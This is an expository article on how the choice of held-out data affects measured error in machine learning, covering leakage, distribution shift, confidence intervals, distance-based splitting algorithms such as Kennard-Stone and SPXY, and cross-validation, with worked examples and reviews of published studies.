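# How the choice of held-out data changes the measured error of AI systems

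## What a held-out error rate estimates

Developers usually measure the error of an AI system on held-out data, meaning samples that they kept out of its training. A spam filter that mislabels 100 of 1,000 held-out messages has a measured error of 10%. People tend to read this figure as a forecast that the filter will mislabel about one message in ten once it is in use. The accuracy of that forecast depends on how the developers chose the 1,000 messages and what else they used them for. The same is true for a chatbot, where the samples may be prompts and an error may be a reply that a grader judges harmful.

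### Why training data will not do

Here, a model is a function that takes an input, such as an e-mail, and returns an output, such as "spam". Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the known answers in the training set as closely as possible. Counting the model's mistakes on the training set underestimates its error on new data, because training fits the model to the quirks of that sample as well as to patterns that will recur. At the extreme, a model may simply memorise its training data, a worry Raschka raises at the start of an introduction to model evaluation, and then fail on everything new.

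For linear regression, the average gap between training error and error on new data is known exactly. A linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of $p$ input variables, with weights chosen to minimize the average squared error on $n$ training samples. If the true relationship is linear and the outcomes have random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is $\sigma^2(1 + p/n)$ on new outcomes at the same inputs and $\sigma^2(1 - p/n)$ on the training data, according to *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors*, a chapter from a statistics course. With a noise variance of 1, 20 variables and 100 samples, the error is 1.2 on new outcomes and 0.8 on the training data. Predicting with the true weights would give an average error of 1.0, so the training error is lower than any predictor could expect to achieve on new data.

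The gap, $2\sigma^2 p/n$, grows with the number of weights. A regression with at least as many variables as samples fits its training data perfectly, whatever the true relationship is. The model with the lowest training error therefore tends to be the most flexible one.

Developers avoid this problem by dividing their data. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to compare candidate models or settings, such as how many variables to include or how long to train. They leave the test set alone until they have settled on one model, and use it only to report that model's error. The term "held-out set" covers both validation and test sets. The validation set cannot also serve as the test set, because a developer who changes a model after seeing its validation score has let the validation samples shape the model.

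### Loss, bias and variance

A loss function $L(y, f(x))$ gives each prediction $f(x)$ a number that is larger the worse the prediction matches the true answer $y$. Zero-one loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise; squared-error loss is $(y - f(x))^2$. The expected error of a model $f$ is its average loss over the whole population $P$ that the samples come from:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P[L(Y, f(X))].$$

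Nobody has the whole population. What an evaluator has is $m$ held-out samples, and the average held-out loss is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(y_i, f(x_i)).$$

With zero-one loss this is just the share of mistakes.

An estimator is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from a sample, and $\hat R$ is an estimator of $R_P(f)$. Its bias is its average over many samples minus the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. Its mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so a large bias or a large variance is enough to make the error large.

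The regression example has both kinds of failure. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the training error varies little from one dataset to the next (a standard deviation of about 0.13), but it is centred on about 0.8 when the correct value is about 1.2. A test set of ten new outcomes gives estimates centred on 1.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.54. Measured by mean squared error, the ten-outcome test set gives the worse estimate. A test set of twenty gives a better estimate than the training error, and larger test sets improve it further, while the bias of the training error stays the same as long as the model and its training set are unchanged.

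Statisticians also use "bias" and "variance" to describe models. In course slides by Gardos (2026), bias is the error of a model too simple to capture the pattern, and variance is the instability of a model that changes a lot when refitted on another training sample.

### Three errors behind one number

An error rate of 10% may refer to any of three quantities. Let $\hat f_n$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from $n$ samples, and let $Q$ be the population of inputs the model receives in use.

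- The error of this fitted model, $R_P(\hat f_n)$.
- The average error of the models that the procedure produces from training sets of size $n$, written $R_{P,n}(A) = \mathbb{E}[R_P(\hat f_n)]$, where the average runs over the training sets that might have turned up.
- Deployment error, $R_Q(\hat f_n)$.

A company about to release a model cares about that model's error, while a researcher proposing a training method cares about the average error of models trained with it, since other people will run the method on other data. The two can differ because a sound method can produce a poor model from an unlucky training sample. *Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors* criticizes the inconsistent use of "test error", which some authors apply to the fitted model's error and others to the average.

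Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, describe a typical mistake in which a paper claims that logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, "performs well on this problem", but supports this claim about the method with the held-out error of one fitted model. They also prove that a method's performance is much harder to establish than a fitted model's. A held-out set of reasonable size is enough to judge a fitted model. To judge a method by running it on data and observing the results, an evaluator needs many times $n$ samples in total, where $n$ is the training set size, unless something more is known about the method.

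Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, note that a fitted model's own error and the average error of its training procedure nearly coincide for methods whose error levels off quickly as the training set grows, but can differ substantially for very flexible methods, such as random forests with many input variables. Cross-validation, which splits the data repeatedly and averages the held-out errors, estimates the procedure's average error better than it estimates the fitted model's own error, at least in the linear models analysed by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) in *Cross-validation*.

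People usually assume that held-out error estimates deployment error. In a 2025 lecture at the University of Washington, students are invited to picture the random test point as a sample they will encounter after deploying the model, which assumes $Q = P$. This assumption is sometimes reasonable, but it needs a separate argument because the held-out data cannot confirm it. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) turn the assumption into a rule that test data should reflect the new observations the model will be applied to.

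A similar ambiguity arises in evaluating language models. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. That wider universe corresponds to $P$, but it may still be quite different from what users ask. In 2026 comments on another NIST draft, Princeton University researchers cited a growing number of field reports of AI agents that did not behave in real use as their benchmark results had suggested. These reports are reason enough to distinguish $P$ from $Q$, although they are not controlled measurements of the gap.

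### Why measured error departs from deployment error

Suppose a developer measures the error of a model $\hat f_{\text{part}}$, trained on part of the data, and then releases $\hat f_{\text{all}}$, retrained on all of it. The discrepancy splits into three differences:

$$\hat R - R_Q(\hat f_{\text{all}}) = [\hat R - R_P(\hat f_{\text{part}})] + [R_P(\hat f_{\text{part}}) - R_P(\hat f_{\text{all}})] + [R_P(\hat f_{\text{all}}) - R_Q(\hat f_{\text{all}})].$$

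If the held-out samples are independent draws from $P$ that played no part in building the model, the first bracket is pure chance and averages zero. Selection optimism and leakage push it below zero. The second bracket is the cost of the smaller training set, and the third is distribution shift. That makes five sources in all:

1. Sampling noise: a finite held-out set contains, by luck, more or fewer hard cases than the population does, as a fair coin may land heads seven times in ten.
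2. A smaller training set: the model under test learned from less data than the released one, so its error is usually higher, like the mock-exam mark of a pupil who is two thirds of the way through the course.
3. Selection optimism: the candidate with the best score usually owes part of that score to luck, as does the winner of an office sweepstake who takes himself for a judge of horses.
4. Leakage: information about the held-out samples reached the model during training, as when a student has seen the exam paper beforehand.
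5. Distribution shift: the held-out samples come from a different population from the inputs in use, as in a survey of a town's fitness taken at the door of its gym.

More data cures the first of these outright. It also shrinks the second, because error levels off as training sets grow and the last fifth of a large dataset changes little. (A developer who releases the very model that was tested, without retraining, does not have this problem at all.)

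A larger validation set reduces selection optimism when the list of candidates is fixed, because luck has less effect on each candidate's score. But developers seldom stick to a fixed list. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one passes the usual significance test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) say overfitting is a problem "even when data are plentiful", since analysts keep forming new hypotheses after seeing the results of the last ones. Even a small test set removes this optimism if nobody has consulted it.

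Collecting more samples does not fix leakage or distribution shift. Another thousand samples from a contaminated source are contaminated too, and another thousand gym members are no more representative of the town. Changing where the samples come from or who can see them does help. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 that withholds its datasets from model developers, because benchmark items that get into training data inflate the results.

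### What the standard error covers

Return to the spam filter, with 100 errors in 1,000 independent samples. Each sample is either an error or not, and if the true rate is $p$, a single such outcome has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $m$ independent outcomes divides the variance by $m$. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is the square root of the result, with the measured rate $\hat p$ standing in for the unknown $p$:

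$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or about 0.95 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8.1% to 11.9%. An evaluator who drew fresh samples many times and computed an interval each time would catch the true rate in about 95% of them. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

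Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every language-model score, and notes that most published results omit it. The omission matters most for small tests. HumanEval, a Python coding benchmark, has 164 questions, so a 10% error rate on it would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, re-analysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

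The formula is valid only if the samples are independent. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several answers wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping in real model results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. In the spam example, if the 1,000 messages were 100 batches of ten near-identical ones, the test would in effect have only 100 samples, and the standard error would be 3 points.

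The right error bar also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. A language model may answer the same question differently on two tries, so its score varies with both the questions drawn and the answers it happens to give. Repeating each question reduces only the variation from answers. In Miller's worked example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The usual formula gives a valid interval for claims about similar questions in general. NIST points out that this interval is too wide for an evaluator interested only in the fixed set of questions, who can ignore the variation from drawing them.

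Even a correct confidence interval accounts only for sampling noise. Suppose the 1,000 messages came from office accounts, and the filter errs on 15% of students' mail. That rate is outside the interval of 8.1% to 11.9%. With 100,000 office messages and the same 10% measured error, the interval would shrink to between 9.8% and 10.2%, but the filter would still err on 15% of students' mail.

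## Choosing which samples to hold out

Most evaluators start with a single dataset and must choose which part to keep out of training. They can choose samples at random or use a rule based on the samples' characteristics. Such rules are popular in chemistry and soil science, where a dataset may contain only a hundred samples and each one requires a laboratory measurement. Switching from random selection to a rule can change the measured error a great deal, even when the final model hardly changes.

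### Random and stratified splits

A random split gives every sample the same chance of being held out. If the dataset consists of independent draws from a population $P$, then so does the held-out part, and the average held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of the fitted model's error on $P$. *Starting Off on the Wrong Foot* (Guo, Dong and Quan, 2026), a paper on preparing insurance data, calls random sampling the easiest way to meet this condition.

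The drawback of random selection is that chance can leave a rare class out of the held-out set. Suppose a dataset has 200 samples, ten of them from a rare class, and the evaluator holds out 40 at random. On average two of the rare samples are held out, but about one split in ten holds out none, and the measured error then doesn't reflect how the system performs on the rare class.

Stratified splitting removes this kind of luck. The evaluator sorts the samples by class and splits each class at random in the same proportion, so the 40 held-out samples always include exactly two rare ones. For the overall error rate the gain is usually modest. If class $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the data and the model errs on a share $p_c$ of that class, stratifying lowers the variance of the measured rate from $p(1-p)/m$ to

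$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_c w_c\, p_c(1-p_c),$$

assuming that the class shares in the dataset match those in the population. The saving depends on how much the error rate differs between classes. Take a spam filter with a 10% error rate that errs on 30% of spam, which is a fifth of the mail, and on 5% of everything else. With 1,000 held-out messages, stratifying lowers the standard error from 0.95 to 0.89 percentage points. It helps more when the evaluator also reports the error on the rare class alone, because the number of rare samples in the held-out set no longer varies.

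### Splits based on distance

Stratifying balances only the variable that the evaluator sorted by. The Kennard-Stone algorithm, which dates from 1969, looks at all the input variables at once and tries to spread the training set over their whole range. Stevens and Ramirez-Lopez (2026), in *Selecting representative calibration samples*, a guide to a software package for spectroscopy, give the steps:

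1. Find the two samples that are farthest apart and put them in the training set.
2. For each remaining sample, find the distance to its nearest training sample. Move the sample for which this distance is largest into the training set.
3. Repeat step 2 until the training set has the planned size.

Whatever remains becomes the held-out set. There is no randomness, so a dataset has only one Kennard-Stone split of a given size (ties aside).

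The distance in step 2 never increases as samples are added to the training set. When the algorithm stops, every leftover sample is therefore at least as close to some training sample as any two training samples are to each other. The inputs a model receives in use may be farther from the training samples than this.

SPXY, short for sample set partitioning based on joint x–y distances, follows the same steps but includes the outcome $y$ in the distance. For samples $p$ and $q$,

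$$d_{xy}(p,q) = \frac{d_x(p,q)}{\max d_x} + \frac{d_y(p,q)}{\max d_y},$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the distances in inputs and in outcomes, and the maxima run over all pairs in the dataset. Dividing by the maxima gives inputs and outcomes equal weight, whatever their units.

Duplex is designed to give both the training set and the held-out set good coverage. It puts the two samples farthest apart in the training set and the next farthest pair in the held-out set. It then assigns the remaining samples to the two sets in turn, based on their distance from the samples already in each set (Stevens and Ramirez-Lopez, 2024, *DUPLEX algorithm for calibration sampling*).

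### Six points and a straight line

A small example shows how these rules affect the measured error. Six samples have inputs $x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10$ and outcomes $y = x^2$, and the model is a straight line fitted to three of them. Kennard-Stone first picks the two most distant inputs, 0 and 10, for training. It then adds 4, the remaining input farthest from its nearest chosen neighbour. The fitted line is roughly $y = 10.3x - 9.5$. At the held-out inputs 1, 2 and 3, it predicts 0.8, 11.2 and 21.5, while the true values are 1, 4 and 9. The mean squared error is about 69.

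If the two halves are swapped, the line fitted to $x = 1$, 2 and 3 is roughly $y = 4x - 3.3$. It misses by only 3.3 at both 0 and 4, but at $x = 10$ it predicts 36.7 where the true value is 100. The held-out mean squared error is about 1,344, nearly twenty times higher than before the swap, and almost all of it comes from that one point.

Interpolation is predicting between training points, and extrapolation is predicting outside their range. A line that meets the curve $y = x^2$ at $x = a$ and $x = b$ differs from it by $(x-a)(x-b)$. The size of this error is at most $(b-a)^2/4$ between $a$ and $b$, but it grows without limit as $x$ moves away from them on either side. Kennard-Stone always trains on the most distant pair, so in this example the held-out points test only interpolation. After the swap, all three held-out points lie outside the training range, one of them far outside.

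There are 20 ways to choose three training points out of six, and a random split is equally likely to use any of them. Their held-out errors range from 69 to 2,178, with an average of about 787. Kennard-Stone and SPXY choose the same three training points, which give the lowest error. Duplex chooses 0, 3 and 10, which give the second lowest, 114.

No straight line has a mean squared error below about 87 over all six points, so the figure of 69 is better than any line could achieve on the full dataset. The Kennard-Stone line fits well, with an error of 98 over the six points, compared with 672 for the line fitted to 1, 2 and 3. The algorithm chose a good training set, but the samples it left over gave a poor estimate of the error. Random splitting has a different weakness, which is that any single split may give an error far from the average of 787.

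### Splits that make the two parts alike

Chemists often call a Kennard-Stone training set representative, meaning that it covers the range of the data, while statisticians tend to use the word for a sample that contains each kind of case in its true proportion. A training set chosen to cover the range overrepresents extreme samples and leaves too few of them for testing, so several newer methods aim for matching proportions instead.

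One way to measure the match is the energy distance. For held-out samples $t_1,\dots,t_m$ and the full dataset $o_1,\dots,o_N$ it is

$$\frac{2}{mN}\sum_{j,i}\lVert t_j-o_i\rVert-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'}\lVert t_j-t_{j'}\rVert-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,i'}\lVert o_i-o_{i'}\rVert .$$

The first term is small when the held-out samples lie close to the bulk of the data. The second lowers the total when the held-out samples are spread out, which keeps them from all gathering in the middle. The third is the same for every split. The total is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical.

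*Support points* (2016) defines support points as the set of points that minimizes this distance. These points may not be actual samples, so *Sample selection from a given dataset to validate machine learning models* (2021) takes the nearest real sample to each one. It holds out 20% of the data this way while keeping the class proportions.

Guo and colleagues tested a method of this kind, called SPlit, on simulated insurance claims. They split the data 70:30 and counted the extreme claims, those above the 97th percentile, in the test set, where they expected 90. Over 100 repetitions, the count averaged 89.86 for random splits and 89.77 for SPlit, but its standard deviation was 7.72 for random splits and only 1.28 for SPlit. Random splitting was no more biased than SPlit, but it was noisier, which matters to someone who can make only one split.

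The gain was less clear on real data. Guo and colleagues combined SPlit with a new way of choosing input variables and compared the result with an older system on 67,856 Australian car insurance policies, using the same test set for both. With the smallest search budget, the new system's test error was about 2.4% lower. With larger budgets, the two systems' errors differed by less than 0.15%, and the older system's error was slightly lower at the largest budget. Because the variable selection also changed, these differences can't be attributed to the split alone.

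Matching also has two limits that no algorithm can remove. It makes the held-out set resemble the dataset, so if the dataset came from office workers' mail, the held-out set will too. It also needs similar samples to put on both sides of the split. In the six-point example, no other point is similar to the one at 10, so only one side can have a point like it. Eight of the 20 splits tie for the lowest energy distance, but their held-out errors range from 114 to 1,318.

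### Validation accuracy against a blind test

With real data, the true error is unknown, so nobody can check which split estimated it best. Xu and Goodacre (2018), in *On Splitting Training and Validation Set*, avoided this problem by simulating three populations, each with three classes and ten input variables. The classes overlapped to a different degree in each population, so the best possible classifier would be right 97.5% of the time on the easiest, 90% on the middle one and 65.6% on the hardest. From each population they drew datasets of 30, 100 and 1,000 samples, plus a blind test set of 1,000 samples that they did not use to build the models.

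Xu and Goodacre used two common classifiers, partial least squares discriminant analysis and a linear support vector machine, each with one setting that controls model complexity. For each of the 18 combinations of nine datasets and two classifiers, they split the data in many ways, including Kennard-Stone and SPXY with between 10% and 80% of the samples in training, several forms of cross-validation, and the bootstrap, which draws training samples at random with replacement. For each way of splitting, they chose the setting with the best validation accuracy, retrained the classifier with that setting on the full dataset, and scored it on the blind test set.

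With 1,000 samples, the choice of splitting method made almost no difference. With 30, validation accuracy varied widely, most of all for Kennard-Stone and SPXY. For these two methods, validation accuracy was generally lower than blind-test accuracy when only 10–20% of the samples were in training, and generally higher when more than half were. On the middle and hardest populations, several of their settings gave a validation accuracy of 100%, although the best possible classifier would be right only 90% and 65.6% of the time, respectively. SPXY gave more optimistic estimates than Kennard-Stone. For the support vector machine on 30 samples from the easiest population, validation accuracy reached 100% with 30% of the samples in training under SPXY, but required at least 70% under Kennard-Stone.

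Blind-test accuracy usually varied little with the splitting choice. In 15 of the 18 cases, the best choice beat the median choice by no more than 3%, measured relative to the median. In the other three, the gains were about 8%, 8% and 16%. Those cases all used datasets of 30 or 100 samples, and no single method was best in all three.

Part of this stability comes from the design, because Xu and Goodacre always retrained on the full dataset, so a split could affect the final model only by changing one setting. Comparing with the median also leaves out some bad outcomes. For partial least squares on 30 samples from the easiest population, blind-test accuracy was 92.5% with the best choice and 91.9% with the median choice, but 63.7% with the worst. Xu and Goodacre explain that in a few extreme splits, with most of the samples in training, different settings all scored 100% on validation, and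 their script broke the tie by taking the simplest model, which was too simple.

Apart from such ties, Kennard-Stone and SPXY mostly led to reasonable settings despite their misleading validation scores. Choosing a setting requires only a ranking of the candidates. If a split makes every candidate look better by a similar amount, the best one still comes first, although its reported accuracy is too high. For general use, Xu and Goodacre favour random splitting with at least 100 repeats and 50–70% of the samples in training.

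### Fifteen datasets, each split six ways

More recently, Tan and Grellois (2026) compared six ways of making a 70:30 split on real data in *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train–Test Splitting Methods*, a University of Sheffield study. They applied each to 15 public classification datasets with between 150 and 253,680 samples. One was their own method, which starts from a stratified split and swaps samples of the same class between the two parts whenever a swap makes the parts more alike. For each split, an automated tool compared eight kinds of model, tuned the best one and scored it on the held-out 30% using weighted F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's samples that it finds. Weighted F1 averages these scores according to class size, and a perfect model scores 1.

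The similarity of the two parts, on a scale from 0 to 100%, is based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples that takes all the variables together. The table gives the average similarity and F1 over all 15 datasets, followed by the F1 on three of them.

| Split | Similarity | Mean F1 | F1, EEG recordings | F1, heart failure | F1, diabetes survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
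| Random | 78.9% | 0.860 | 0.965 | 0.760 | 0.796 |
| Stratified | 80.2% | 0.866 | 0.964 | 0.821 | 0.786 |
| Kennard-Stone | 6.9% | 0.865 | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.897 |
| SPXY | 9.7% | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.909 | 0.706 |
| Duplex | 30.0% | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.835 | 0.683 |
| Optimised by swapping | 89.0% | 0.874 | 0.964 | 0.810 | 0.796 |

Tan and Grellois compared each split with 50 random reshuffles of the same data, measured the difference in standard deviations, $z$, and defined the similarity as $e^{-z}$, or 100% where $z$ was negative. If $z$ roughly follows a normal distribution, random splits should average about 76%, so the 78.9% is what chance alone would produce and doesn't show that random splitting failed. Kennard-Stone's 6.9% is far below anything chance would give, and almost all of it comes from one dataset with a similarity of 100%. On nearly all the others, the similarity was close to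 zero.

The F1 scores are harder to interpret because each splitting method was scored on a different test set. On the EEG recordings, Kennard-Stone scored 0.701 and random splitting scored 0.965, but on the heart failure data, Kennard-Stone scored 0.887 and random splitting scored 0.760. Tan and Grellois suggest that broader coverage in training can help a model learn on some datasets. They may be right, but these scores can't establish it, because the samples Kennard-Stone left for testing may have been easier. Scoring all the models on one common test set, as Xu and Goodacre did, would separate the two explanations.

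Chance also plays a part, since Tan and Grellois ran each split with a single random seed. The heart failure dataset has 299 patients, so each test set had about 90. Stratified splitting differs little from random splitting, yet it came out 0.061 ahead on this dataset, about half of Kennard-Stone's lead. The EEG dataset has 14,980 samples, too many for sampling noise to explain a gap of 0.264. However, for large datasets the study used a fast version of Kennard-Stone that works with at most 500 samples, which may have contributed to the gap.

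On the diabetes survey, the largest dataset, the two most closely related methods gave contrasting results: Kennard-Stone scored 0.897, above random splitting, and SPXY scored 0.706, below it. The study applied SPXY separately within each class, unlike the original algorithm, and applied Kennard-Stone without regard to class. Kennard-Stone may therefore have left a test set with a different mix of classes, which could explain this difference, but the published scores are not enough to tell whether it did.

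Tan and Grellois also divided the datasets by whether random splitting scored below 0.85. On average, every other method beat random splitting in the low-scoring group and did worse in the high-scoring group. They conclude that the splitting method matters most on difficult datasets. This is hard to accept from the grouping alone, because sorting datasets by the random split's own score puts its unlucky draws in one group and its lucky draws in the other. Even stratified splitting scored 0.036 higher than random splitting in the low-scoring group and 0.019 lower in the high-scoring group.

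### Good training sets with poor leftovers

The best argument for distance-based selection is that a random training set may miss part of the input range when samples are few. *Nanoparticle Skin Penetration* uses Kennard-Stone and two clustering methods on a small dataset because a random division might leave some input features out of the training set. *Titania*, which presents a tool for predicting molecular properties, describes Kennard-Stone as common in its field because the algorithm selects representative subsets.

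Coverage matters even more when measuring the outcome is expensive. Kennard-Stone uses only the inputs, so a laboratory can scan a thousand soil samples cheaply and use it to choose which hundred to send for chemical analysis. SPXY cannot do this because it needs the outcomes in advance. The benefit of coverage can be large. If the relationship in the six-point example were truly a straight line with some random noise, a slope estimated from 0, 4 and 10 would have about one twenty-fifth of the variance of one estimated from 1, 2 and 3. However, Stevens and Ramirez-Lopez warn that Kennard-Stone tends to pick outliers, which may be faulty measurements, and recommend screening for them first.

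The samples left over after Kennard-Stone selection are not necessarily a good test set. Kieling, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectroscopy Analysis with Machine Learning Regression*, predicted the carbon content of Brazilian soils from infrared scans and tried Kennard-Stone test sets of different sizes. The mean squared error was 0.294 with 40% of the data held out, 0.203 with 30%, 0.183 with 20% and 0.159 with 10%. Ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out a random tenth of the data at a time, gave 0.232, and holding out one scan at a time gave 0.245.

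The order in which Kennard-Stone picks samples explains the fall better than the larger training set does. As the test set shrinks, the algorithm moves the samples farthest from the training set into training, so the remaining test samples are closer and closer to ones the model has already seen. The larger training set might explain some of the fall, but ten-fold cross-validation also trains on 90% of the data, and its error was higher. The error on a single test set of this size is also noisy. It varied between the ten folds with a standard deviation of 0.113, so 0.159 would not be surprising for one random fold.

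Kieling and colleagues call the results for the two smallest test sets "artificial or misleading". They settle on either cross-validation or a Kennard-Stone test set of 30%, because the error at that size is close to the cross-validated one. But the error at 30% is below both cross-validation figures, and it jumps to 0.293 at 35%. Picking the test share after seeing these errors also lets the held-out samples influence the choice.

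Repeated measurements make the problem worse. Once Kennard-Stone has put one of two near-identical samples in training, the other is almost no distance from the training set, so the algorithm will pick it last. *The Relevance of Goodness‐of‐fit, Robustness and Prediction Validation Categories of OECD‐QSAR Principles* reports that a split of this kind divided pairs of repeated measurements between the two sets, and that the test scores then looked much like the misleading scores on training data. Kieling and colleagues scanned every soil sample twice, so the same leakage probably made their cross-validated errors too low, unless both scans of a sample stayed on the same side of each split. The Duplex function that Stevens and Ramirez-Lopez describe has an option to keep related samples together.

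An evaluator who wants good coverage in training and a fair estimate of the error can choose the test set separately from the training set. *Nanoparticle Skin Penetration* set aside a random 20% of its data as a test set, then used Kennard-Stone and the clustering methods to divide the remaining 80% into training and validation sets. With a dataset of 100 samples, the test set would have 20, and a measured error rate of 10% would have a standard error of almost 7 percentage points.

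## Choosing the split size and the number of folds

An evaluator with 100 samples who holds out 20 for testing gets a noisy error estimate, but holding out 50 leaves only half the data for training. Cross-validation reduces this problem by using every sample for both training and testing, though never both for the same fitted model. It requires several rounds of training, and the error bar on its estimate is hard to calculate.

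### The procedures

All the procedures below randomly split a dataset of $n$ samples. After measuring the error, developers usually use all $n$ samples to train the model they release.

- Single holdout: set aside $m$ samples, train on the rest, and average the loss over the $m$. According to Berrar (2024), in *Cross-validation*, the held-out share is often 10–30%.
- Monte Carlo splitting: repeat the single holdout $S$ times with a fresh random split each time, and average the results.
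- $k$-fold cross-validation: divide the data into $k$ folds of equal size. For each fold, train on the other $k-1$ and compute the losses on that fold.
- Leave-one-out: use $k=n$, so that each sample is a fold of its own.
- Repeated $k$-fold: run $k$-fold cross-validation $R$ times with fresh random folds, and average.
- Bootstrap: draw $n$ samples with replacement, train on the draw, and compute the losses on the samples it missed. Repeat many times and average.

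In $k$-fold cross-validation each sample gets exactly one held-out loss, and the measured error is

$$\hat R_{\text{CV}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,\hat f_{-j(i)}(x_i)\big),$$

where $\hat f_{-j(i)}$ is the model trained without the fold that contains sample $i$.

The bootstrap needs a correction. A draw misses any given sample with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, which is about 0.368, so a typical training set contains only 63.2% of the distinct samples. The average loss on the missed samples, called the out-of-bag error, is therefore usually too high, while the training error is too low. The .632 rule, which goes back to Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, mixes the two:

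$$\hat R_{.632}=0.368\,\hat R_{\text{train}}+0.632\,\hat R_{\text{oob}}.$$

The .632 bootstrap rule underestimates the error of a model that memorises its training data. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and the model copies the label of the nearest training sample. Its training error is zero, since every training sample is its own nearest neighbour, and its out-of-bag error is about 50%. The rule weights these errors by 0.368 and 0.632, which gives an estimate of 31.6%, although no model can be expected to do better than 50% on coin tosses.

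Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, introduced the .632+ rule for such cases. It replaces the out-of-bag error's weight of 0.632 with $0.632/(1-0.368r)$, where $r$ measures overfitting as the gap between out-of-bag and training error, divided by the gap that would arise if the inputs carried no information about the outcomes. For the coin tosses, $r=1$, so the out-of-bag error gets all the weight and the estimate is 50%.

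### What training on fewer samples costs

The learning curve gives the average error as a function of the number of training samples $t$, so it shows how much a smaller training set raises the error.

The earlier linear regression had 20 input variables, 100 samples and a noise variance of 1. Its average error was 1.2 on new outcomes at the same inputs, and it is slightly higher on entirely new samples. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, a formula that Bates and colleagues quote implies that a model trained on $t$ samples has an average error of $1+20/(t-21)$ on new samples, which is 1.253 for all 100 samples.

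| Folds | Training samples | Average measured error | Excess over 1.253 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.690 | 35% |
| 5 | 80 | 1.339 | 7% |
| 10 | 90 | 1.290 | 3% |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 99 | 1.256 | 0.3% |

With 1,000 samples, the excess would be only 2% for two folds and 0.2% for ten, because the learning curve is nearly flat at that size.

Many learning curves have roughly the form $a+b/t$, where $t$ is the number of training samples. The error measured by $k$-fold cross-validation then exceeds the error of training on all $n$ samples by $b/(n(k-1))$. Going from two folds to five removes three quarters of this excess, and going from five to ten removes a little over half of what is left. Bates and colleagues simulated a logistic regression with 20 inputs and 100 samples, whose average error was 28.7%. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 90 samples, gave 30.4% on average, and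 a single holdout that trained on 80 gave 33.3%.

The best split size is different if only variance matters. *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (Afendras and Markatou, 2015) shows that training on half the data minimises the variance of Monte Carlo splitting for several common methods, when there are far fewer inputs than samples. The paper leaves out bias because correcting for it hardly changes the variance. Without that correction, training on half the data would overstate the error by 35% in the regression example.

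### Which error cross-validation estimates

Bates and colleagues found that cross-validation estimates the average error of a training procedure better than it estimates the error of one fitted model. In ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, a fitted model's true error depends only on its weights, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, which are the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted values. For given inputs, the weights and residuals are statistically independent, so the estimate contains no information about whether a particular fit has a lower or higher true error than average.

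If two laboratories measure outcomes for the same 100 inputs, each with its own random noise, and each fits a regression and cross-validates it, the first laboratory's result estimates the error of the second laboratory's model exactly as well as the error of its own.

The same holds for the bootstrap, and for a single holdout if the developer retrains on all the data afterwards. Outside ordinary linear regression, the independence is only approximate. Bates and colleagues simulated logistic regression and regression with a penalty on large weights, and found that the estimate weakly tracked the fitted model's own error. The distinction hardly matters with few inputs and many samples. When it does matter, developers need a fresh test set to find out whether a particular fit was unlucky.

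### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

The usual standard error for cross-validation is the standard deviation of the $n$ held-out losses divided by $\sqrt n$. This would be right if the losses were independent, but they are not, because losses in the same fold come from the same fitted model, and each sample helps train the models tested on the other folds.

Bates and colleagues write the true variance in terms of three numbers: the variance $a_1$ of a single loss, the covariance $a_2$ of two losses in the same fold, and the covariance $a_3$ of two losses in different folds. If each fold holds $m=n/k$ samples, adding up all the pairs gives

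$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_{\text{CV}})=\frac{1}{n}\,a_1+\frac{m-1}{n}\,a_2+\frac{n-m}{n}\,a_3 .$$

The usual standard error treats the losses on held-out samples as uncorrelated. In one simulation with 90 samples and 1,000 inputs, only four of which mattered, the true variance was 2.65 times the usual estimate. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. The average correlation between losses was only 0.019, but 90 losses form so many pairs that this was enough to multiply the variance by 2.65.

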